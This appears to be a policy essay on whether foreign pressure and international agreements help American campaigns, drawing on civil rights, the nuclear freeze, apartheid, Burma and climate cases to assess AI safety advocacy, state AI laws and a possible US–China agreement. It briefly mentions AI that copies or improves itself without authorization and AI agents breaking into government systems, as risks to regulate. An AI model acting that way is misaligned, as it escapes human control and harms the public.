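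*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) describes how the freeze movement influenced arms talks under Reagan. His administration had wanted to complete a large weapons program before negotiating, but the movement got it to start talks sooner and prepare its own proposals faster. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. They could matter again at the end by helping a sympathetic president win the Senate's consent to a treaty.

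Foreign protest had more effect in two related cases. In the 1950s, Americans and foreigners protested the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Eisenhower preferred other arms control ideas, but Knopf finds that the combined protests led the Eisenhower administration to give a test ban top priority.

In the early 1980s, Western Europeans demonstrated against American plans to base new missiles in their countries. Their governments had leverage because Washington needed their permission to put the missiles there. They had accepted the plan in 1979 along with an American commitment to negotiate with the Soviet Union. Knopf credits European protest with helping to bring about the 1987 treaty that eliminated this class of missile. The treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and by then the American missiles had arrived in Europe despite the protests.

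Historians disagree about how much the American movement mattered. Some recent Reagan biographers portray him as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons who did not need protesters to push him toward arms control. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* counters this view with memos from Reagan's White House. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide advised borrowing the movement's language to win over some of its supporters.

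The memos show that the White House took the movement seriously, but not that it changed its weapons policy in response. Maar argues that Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile defense system took over much of the movement's momentum because it also promised to make people safe from nuclear war. Politicians also used the freeze to win elections and then settled for weak resolutions. AI safety advocates face the same danger if candidates who campaign against the AI industry then accept voluntary promises from it.

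### Apartheid and the limits of state foreign policy

Opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of white rule, used state and local governments more than the freeze movement did. They asked cities, states and universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. By the end of the 1980s, more than twenty states and dozens of cities had adopted some such policy. Protesters also began sit-ins at the South African embassy in Washington in November 1984, and police arrested thousands of people over the following year.

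Reagan opposed broad sanctions against South Africa. In September 1985 he ordered limited ones, hoping to head off a bill in Congress. A year later Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act anyway. It banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of several of its products, including coal, steel and uranium. Reagan vetoed the act, and Congress overrode the veto by 313 to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate, which his own party controlled.

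In the anti-apartheid campaign, Americans were the foreign allies in the boomerang pattern. South Africans such as Desmond Tutu, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1984, asked them to press the South African government. These South Africans gave American campaigners testimony and moral authority, but they had little power to punish Washington if it refused to act. Audie Klotz argues in *Norms in International Relations* (1995) that they still influenced American policy, because an international norm of racial equality changed what Congress considered the national interest. But Americans had just fought over racial equality at home, so it is hard to know how much of the norm came from abroad.

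Researchers also dispute what the sanctions achieved. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) found that the divestment campaign had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African operations. Philip Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), attributes the end of apartheid more to internal resistance, the system's economic inefficiency and the collapse of Soviet communism than to sanctions. Foreign banks also stopped renewing South Africa's loans in 1985, before Congress acted. Supporters of sanctions can reply that white South Africans felt their isolation in ways that share prices would not measure.

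Massachusetts tried the same kind of campaign against Burma's military government. Under a law of June 1996, the state added 10 percent to bids from most companies that did business in Burma, so a $100 bid for a state contract counted as $110. Apple and several other companies left Burma in the months that followed. The European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization because the law also affected their companies, so pressure from foreign governments on Washington now worked against the activists.

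Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it would get in the way of the federal one. The Court found three conflicts:

| Federal law on Burma | Massachusetts law |
|---|---|
| **The president could impose or lift sanctions as conditions changed** | The penalty applied whatever the president decided |
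| **Sanctions covered Americans and new investment** | The penalty also covered foreign companies and existing business |
| **The president was to develop a strategy with other countries** | The law provoked complaints from those countries |

Massachusetts argued that it was only choosing its own suppliers, and that Congress had known about the state law and had not expressly overridden it. The law was still struck down, even though the state shared Congress's goal, because Congress had also decided how hard to press Burma and who should control the pressure.

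The ruling was fairly narrow. The Court did not decide whether Massachusetts could have kept its law if Congress had passed nothing, or rule on the earlier divestment from South Africa. Maryland's highest court had upheld Baltimore's divestment rules in 1989, despite federal sanctions on South Africa. Congress can also permit states to divest, as it did in 2007 for companies in certain industries in Sudan.

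Whether *Crosby* threatened a state AI law would depend largely on the law's purpose. Suppose California barred the sale of AI that copies itself without authorization, in order to protect Californians. Challengers would find little support in *Crosby*, even if legislators had taken the wording from an international appeal, though they could attack the ban on other grounds. If California instead penalized companies from countries that had not endorsed red lines, it would be using its market to change other governments' policies. That law would look much more like the Massachusetts law struck down in *Crosby*, particularly if Congress or the president had adopted a different approach to those countries.

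A state disclosure law can also conflict with federal foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down, by 5 votes to 4, a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments, which favored voluntary settlement of claims. California's SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it concerns present-day risks from products, and nothing the White House has announced from its talks with China conflicts with it.

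### Climate pledges after Washington left

On 1 June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The governors of California, New York and Washington State formed the United States Climate Alliance the same day. Its members promised to meet their share of President Obama's target, a cut of 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. Within days more than a thousand mayors, governors, universities and businesses had signed a declaration called "We Are Still In". The country rejoined the agreement in 2021 and left again in January 2026, when about two dozen governors belonged to the alliance.

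The states could not join the agreement because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties. Their pledges were political promises that no international body could enforce. But governors could carry them out through existing state powers over matters such as electricity and buildings.

The Paris Agreement probably changed little in the leading states. California had passed its main climate law in 2006, and a group of northeastern states had limited emissions from power plants since 2009. Governor Jerry Brown set California's target for 2030 in April 2015, eight months before countries adopted the agreement. Illinois, Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin joined the U.S. Climate Alliance in early 2019, within weeks of Democratic governors replacing Republicans. The agreement had not changed, so the elections explain their decisions better.

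The agreement may have had more influence on how states described and measured their policies. It gave governors a common emissions target and date, and Trump's withdrawal gave them an occasion to promise more in public. Nathan Hultman and colleagues (2020) estimated that existing commitments by states, cities and businesses could cut American emissions to 25 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. The estimate does not separate what they did because of Paris from what they would have done anyway. Comparing members with other states would not settle this either, because states with stronger climate policies were more likely to join.

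California also went further than a pledge by linking its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, which let companies in either place use permits from the other. The Trump administration sued, claiming that California was conducting its own foreign policy, but a federal district judge ruled for the state in 2020. The ruling suggests that a state can coordinate its own regulations with a foreign government in some cases. For example, California might be able to accept the same safety tests as a Canadian province without a treaty.

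The red-lines campaign has not given American states anything as easy to adopt as the Paris target. Its example red lines have no agreed tests, so a governor who promised to respect them could not say what a developer in her state would have to change.

### When outside pressure helped

Foreigners had the most influence when Washington wanted something from them. During the Cold War it wanted the support of new countries and permission to base missiles in Europe. Foreigners have a similar but weaker influence over AI. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI rather than Chinese, and buyers may hesitate if American AI agents keep breaking into government systems. American developers also depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch government is unlikely to risk a trade war over a safety audit.

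A domestic movement also needed someone in the American government who could act on the complaint. The NAACP had a case before the Supreme Court, and anti-apartheid campaigners had a bill and enough votes to override a veto. AI safety advocates largely meet this condition because they have sympathetic legislators, three state laws and a federal bill under revision, but they do not yet have the votes to overcome a determined president.

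Visible events made foreign pressure stronger, but not necessarily more lasting. According to a Commonweal review of Dudziak's book, foreign attention to civil rights faded when the Vietnam War took over the headlines. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Australia's Medicare portal have given foreign governments something concrete to complain about, but those governments might lose interest if American companies start reporting incidents promptly, even if the companies' models remain dangerous. The unenforceable White House accord of September 2026 could also reassure foreign critics, as federal intervention in Little Rock did.

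Presidents also yielded more readily to pressure to start negotiations than to pressure over what an agreement would contain. The dialogue with China fits this pattern, although there is little evidence that foreign campaigners brought that dialogue about. Officials would probably agree more readily to a narrow request, such as a shared test for whether an AI system can copy itself, than to a treaty with an inspection agency, because they could accept the narrow request while keeping their policy of promoting American AI.

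States had the most freedom to pursue an international goal when they used their ordinary powers and Congress had left them room to act. Both conditions hold for state frontier safety laws for now. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would take away much of that room, and a state could not regain it by citing an international agreement that the United States had not joined.

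## How an international agreement could help or hurt a campaign at home

An agreement that the United States joined could help American advocates by giving them an answer to legislators who won't restrict American companies while Chinese ones stay free, forcing Congress to consider limits on AI, and giving judges a text to apply. It would also take up advocates' time and expose them to accusations of working for foreigners. How much it helped would depend mainly on whether the United States had ratified it and whether anyone could check that other countries were complying.

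### What a ratified treaty changes

Simmons (2009) argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that human rights treaties work mainly through the domestic politics of the countries that ratify them. Foreign governments seldom punish violators, because doing so would hurt them too and they have other interests to protect. A country's own citizens have more reason to hold it to its promises, and a treaty can help them do so in the legislature, in court and in protests.

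A treaty changes what a legislature pays attention to. A government may sympathize with a cause and still never find time for it, but once a finished treaty is waiting for approval, doing nothing looks like opposition. The treaty also gives legislators a single text to compare with the status quo. Members of Congress who want stricter AI rules must now choose among the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Simmons expects the largest effects on legislation in Western democracies, perhaps especially where the executive has few other ways to put a proposal before lawmakers. But the executive has to want the treaty, and President Trump might want only his own deal with China.

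A treaty's effect in court depends on the country. The Dutch constitution voids any statute that conflicts with a treaty. But when the United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, it declared that the articles containing those rights were not self-executing, so judges could not apply them without a further statute. The United States would probably attach a similar declaration to an AI treaty.

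Judges could still use a treaty, because American courts try to interpret federal statutes consistently with the country's treaties. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law and a developer challenged an order to suspend a model, arguing that the danger was not "imminent". If a ratified treaty required countries to stop AI that copies itself without authorization, the government could ask the judge to interpret that word in light of the treaty. The treaty would help less if the Secretary of Commerce never issued an order.

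A treaty can encourage people to campaign. Simmons treats the expected value of campaigning as the value of winning multiplied by the chance of winning, and argues that a ratified treaty can raise both. People may come to see a grievance as a right. Because their government has publicly committed itself, legislators are also more willing to listen. Lawyers may take an interest, as may opponents of the government and businesses that depend on good foreign relations, even if they care little about the right itself.

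Most of these effects depend on ratification. The Global Call and the September declaration by 22 leaders don't commit any American official to anything. Advocates can quote them to show that their demands are reasonable, but not to accuse the US government of breaking a commitment.

### Do small effects in democracies apply to AI?

Simmons expects treaties on civil and political rights to do little for campaigners in stable democracies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that people in a stable democracy value one more legal protection at only 1 point, because they already have most of what they need. If they have a 60 percent chance of winning it, campaigning is worth 0.6 points. In a country halfway to democracy, the protection might be worth 6 points with a 40 percent chance of success, so campaigning is worth 2.4 points. In a dictatorship, it might be worth 9 points, but with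 a 5 percent chance of success, campaigning is worth only 0.45. A treaty that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 points in the stable democracy and 0.6 in the country halfway there. In the dictatorship, a treaty may barely change the chance of success.

This reasoning assumes that the democracy already protects its citizens, but the United States mostly doesn't do so on AI. For example, no federal law or state frontier AI law bans AI that copies itself. People who fear such AI might value a ban at 6 points rather than 1, while still having a democracy's 60 percent chance of success. The same treaty would then add 0.6 points, as much as in the country halfway to democracy. By Simmons's logic, an AI treaty could matter more to American campaigners than another treaty on free speech would.

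An AI treaty may help a campaign at home less than the rights treaties Simmons studied. Large majorities of Americans already want AI rules, so they don't need a treaty to see that the issue matters. Simmons also studied rights whose beneficiaries, such as prisoners or women facing discrimination at work, can often tell that they stand to benefit. A law against catastrophic AI risks would protect nearly everyone a little, so each person has a reason to leave the campaigning to others.

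A country can also achieve more alone on human rights than on AI safety. A government can stop torturing prisoners whatever its neighbors do, so it gains little from their promises. But a model trained in China could help someone start an epidemic that reached Ohio. Americans would therefore gain something from other countries' promises on AI, and an AI treaty would resemble arms control treaties more than the human rights treaties Simmons studied.

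### Bargaining at home and abroad

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) argues that a leader who negotiates an international agreement plays two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators and interest groups at home who must accept the result. Putnam calls the set of agreements that could win approval at home the leader's win-set. A foreign concession can enlarge the win-set by winning over people who would have opposed the same policy if their country had acted alone.

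Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already wanted the promised policy for domestic reasons but were losing the argument. They won it once they could present the policy as part of an international bargain. He argues that neither foreign pressure nor these domestic allies would have been enough alone.

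Senators have long worried about the United States acting alone. In July 1997 they voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries without also limiting those from developing countries, such as China, over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate.

Only the president both negotiates with other governments and deals with politics at home. If he dislikes an agreement, he can refuse to negotiate it, even if two thirds of the senators would approve it. Advocates with foreign allies cannot get around his refusal by persuading twenty other governments.

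### A hypothetical senator and the China objection

Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China overtake the United States. A hypothetical senator opposes a ban on AI that improves itself without human authorization, because Chinese labs would be free to build it. In this example, with invented numbers, she thinks the risk of disaster from unrestricted labs in each country does 20 points of expected harm to Americans. A ban would make Americans lose 10 points of benefits. If only the United States adopted one, falling behind China would do another 50 points of harm.

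| Who adopts the ban | Risk from American labs | Risk from Chinese labs | Lost benefits | Falling behind | Total cost to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither country** | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Only the United States** | 0 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| **Both countries** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The senator would most like a ban in both countries, but she prefers no ban to one that applies only in the United States. She can therefore oppose the American bill and still want a treaty.

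Suppose China offers a pledge that nobody can check, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will comply. If the United States adopts the ban too, the expected loss is 30 percent of 10 plus 70 percent of 80, or 59 points. She expects to lose only 40 points with no ban, so the pledge doesn't change her vote. If inspections made her 90 percent confident, the expected loss would fall to 17 points and she would support the ban. She would switch at about 57 percent confidence. Inspections would also reduce the loss if China cheated, because the United States could drop its own ban as soon as it found out.

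In this example, advocates could do without a treaty if she put the harm from falling behind at 5 points instead of 50. The total harm from an American ban would then be 35 points, and she would support it whatever China did. A two-week delay for an outside audit gives Chinese developers very little advantage, so the China objection is much weaker against audits and incident reports than against a ban. Advocates of these weaker measures can try to persuade her that the measures would do little harm, which is easier than securing a treaty.

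Many of the red lines that campaigners propose would be difficult to verify. Inspectors could count advanced chips and monitor large data centers, which are hard to hide. They would have more trouble proving that a permitted data center was not running a forbidden experiment, because the same chips can be used for permitted and forbidden work. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on self-improvement, but it would also stop some harmless work.

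Some senators may cite China when they oppose regulation for other reasons. A verified agreement would take away that argument but wouldn't necessarily win their votes.

### What experiments found about international law and opinion

If voters dislike breaking international agreements, an agreement can help advocates even when foreign governments won't enforce it. To test whether they do, researchers tell a random part of a survey sample that a policy would violate international law, then compare that group's answers with everyone else's. In an influential working paper from 2008, *Reputation and the Effect of International Law on Preferences and Beliefs*, Michael Tomz asked Americans about economic sanctions against Burma over its human rights abuses. Those who were told that the sanctions would break international law were less likely to support them.

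Torture is a harder test because people may put national security above the law. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace, 2013) used experiments in two national surveys and found that legal commitments reduced Americans' support for torture. But *International law, constitutional law, and public support for torture* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) tested arguments from both kinds of law and found that neither produced a statistically significant fall in support. The studies used different wording, and effects this modest are easy to miss.

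Voters' existing opinions of a policy may matter more than whether their leader promised it in an agreement. Chaudoin (2012) separated voters' dislike of a leader's inconsistency in breaking an agreement from their opinion of the policy. In the published version of his trade experiment, *Promises or Policies?* (2014), an agreement mattered mainly to people without strong views on trade. Those with strong views judged the policy itself. Many Americans probably have no firm view on questions such as how often to audit a frontier developer, so an agreement might influence them. It would do much less to persuade someone who already believed that any AI regulation helped China.

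Advocates also need to know whether a treaty moves opinion more than an unsigned norm does. *Public Preferences for International Law* addresses this most directly. In its experiment, some Japanese respondents learned that their country's practices violated binding legal commitments, and others that the practices differed from what similar countries did. The legal commitment had the stronger effect. Wallace's results point partly the other way, because the Americans he surveyed cared little whether the rules against torture were binding. They cared more about how precise the rules were and whether outsiders would enforce them, although precision and enforcement did not always reduce support for torture. The Global Call's examples are not binding and most are imprecise, so neither study gives much reason to think that quoting them would change many minds.

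A treaty can also increase support for acting against countries that break it. According to *Public Preferences for International Law*, Dustin Tingley and Tomz found in 2014 that Americans were more willing to support trade sanctions against countries that had violated international environmental law.

The closest evidence on AI comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether the rules were national or international.

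Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. The preference for international rules over national ones was only about a quarter as large, and it was strongest for AI in war. Americans strongly preferred safety but showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

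Lundgren and Tallberg also tested whether people found safety rules more attractive when the rules were international. In the pooled sample, international rules were 0.4 points less attractive, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the word "international" to a popular safety proposal should therefore neither help nor hurt an American advocate much. But the experiment didn't cover treaties, inspections, or whether China would accept the same limits, so it can't show how voters would respond to the bargain that would change the hypothetical senator's vote.

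### Sixty-seven senators

An AI treaty would need 67 votes under the two-thirds rule if every senator took part. The Foreign Relations Committee normally considers the treaty first, and its chair can leave it there for years. Even if the Senate consents, the president can decline to ratify it. From January 2027, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes, as many as they would need to override a veto.

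Strong verification can help win such votes. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the previous year's missile treaty with the Soviet Union. The treaty let each country inspect the other's missile sites, and a conservative Republican president supported it.

A treaty can also fail when it requires very little of Americans. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the required two-thirds. The convention drew heavily on American disability law, and former Republican leader Bob Dole came to the chamber in his wheelchair to support it. Opponents warned that it would threaten American sovereignty and let UN officials interfere with parents who taught their children at home. AI safety advocates might face a similar campaign even if a treaty only required other countries to adopt California's disclosure rules.

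A president can avoid the two-thirds rule by asking Congress to approve an international agreement by an ordinary law, as it usually does for trade agreements. Democrats would then need four Republican senators instead of 11. The president can also make some agreements on his own authority, but the next president can usually abandon them just as easily.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy in September 2024 but never sent it to the Senate. Senator Ted Cruz complained about this two months later. Advocates who want an international agreement to last have reason to share his view that Congress should vote on it.

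### The charge of foreign influence

Cruz's complaint shows how opponents can turn foreign contacts against a campaign. In a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, he accused European governments of trying to regulate AI inside the United States, and the Biden administration of tying American policy to their agendas (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

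That law doesn't ban political activity in the United States for a foreign government, organization or person, but it requires people who engage in it to register with the Justice Department and disclose their work and payments. Cruz pointed out that GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied officials in Washington. GovAI was also hosting a San Francisco conference on AI safety with the British government's AI Safety Institute.

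These facts show that a foreign group was trying to influence American policy, but the duty to register falls on an agent acting for someone else. Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", which would make it the client. To prove a violation, he would have to show that someone in the United States had acted for GovAI, or that GovAI had acted for the British government. A joint conference and shared research are weak evidence of that. But the law covers acting even at a foreigner's "request", so the accusation is easy to make. Agents of private foreign groups can often register under the ordinary lobbying law instead.

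Prosecution is less likely than bad publicity. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A small nonprofit would still have to hire lawyers to answer a congressional inquiry, and legislators might stop returning its calls.

Members of Congress have kept making the charge. On 21 July 2026, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that tried to influence American AI policy. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) focused mainly on campaigns against data centers and export controls that they linked to China and its allies. It named no AI safety group, and many safety advocates support export controls. One signer, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, became a co-chair of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus four months later. A politician can evidently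 both worry about foreign influence and support AI safety, which gives advocates a reason to be open about their foreign funding and partners.

Signing a public appeal does not make an American group anyone's agent. The risk would rise if the Global Call's organizers in Paris paid an American group to lobby Congress for a bill the organizers had written. Advocates can reduce the risk by drafting their own bills, paying for the work with American money and disclosing who funds them. The record of how state laws spread from California to New York to Illinois also helps, because it shows that Americans wrote them.

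### Nationalist backlash and lost time

Foreign criticism can also make a policy less popular. In *Backlash against naming and shaming* (2020), Jack Snyder argues that criticism from outsiders can humiliate people and make them angry, which lets leaders win support by defending the nation's honor. Rochelle Terman, in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), finds that criticism from a rival tends to provoke defiance, while a friendly government has more influence because the target values the relationship. By this reasoning, a complaint from Australia about the Medicare breach should do American advocates less harm than one from China.

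Governments can exploit such criticism. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that leaders accused of breaking international law try to protect whichever part of their image their supporters value most, whether morality, performance, lawfulness or loyalty to the country. When the International Criminal Court investigated Americans, the first Trump administration presented itself as their protector. Trump appealed to the same loyalty when he called AI controls a "globalist scheme".

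A limit that also binds other countries should cause less resentment than a demand that Americans change their conduct. Who presents the limit also matters. Retired American generals who say that inspections would restrain China will probably persuade more Republican senators than a UN official who says that the world is worried about OpenAI.

Following international negotiations for several years also takes staff away from domestic fights. If a group of ten sent two people to international meetings, it would lose a fifth of its capacity for domestic work. It might then miss an attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to a defense bill, and international talks would not restore the laws lost as a result. Large organizations such as the Future of Life Institute have enough staff to do both. A small group that works on state bills would probably gain little from diplomacy as long as the president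 opposes an agreement.

### Developers beyond the reach of American law

The best reply to these objections is that American law alone cannot remove all the risk from AI. It can regulate a Chinese company that sells AI in the United States, much as European law regulates OpenAI, but it can't stop that company from training a different model for Chinese customers or the Chinese army. Export controls can limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers get, but not what they do with them. In the hypothetical example, even a perfect American ban leaves the 20 points of risk from Chinese labs.

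This gap would be easier to accept if American companies stayed far ahead, because most of the danger would then come from models that American law could regulate. The gap matters more as Chinese developers catch up, and state laws in California or New York can't close it.

Closing it might not require a worldwide treaty, because very few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. A verified agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those companies, and the two governments could at least discuss one in the dialogue they announced in September 2026. Americans who want such an agreement would still do most of their work at home, as the nuclear freeze campaign did, because they would need a president willing to negotiate it and enough senators willing to approve it.

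Advocates disagree about whether to pass American limits first. With a law already in place, Washington could show that it was asking China only for what the United States had already accepted, as it did on human control of nuclear launches. But China would have less reason to bargain for limits that the United States had already adopted. To avoid this, Congress could pass a law that took effect only after the president certified that China had accepted the same limits and inspections. The hypothetical senator could vote for that law today, though a president who opposed the limits could keep it from taking effect by refusing to certify.
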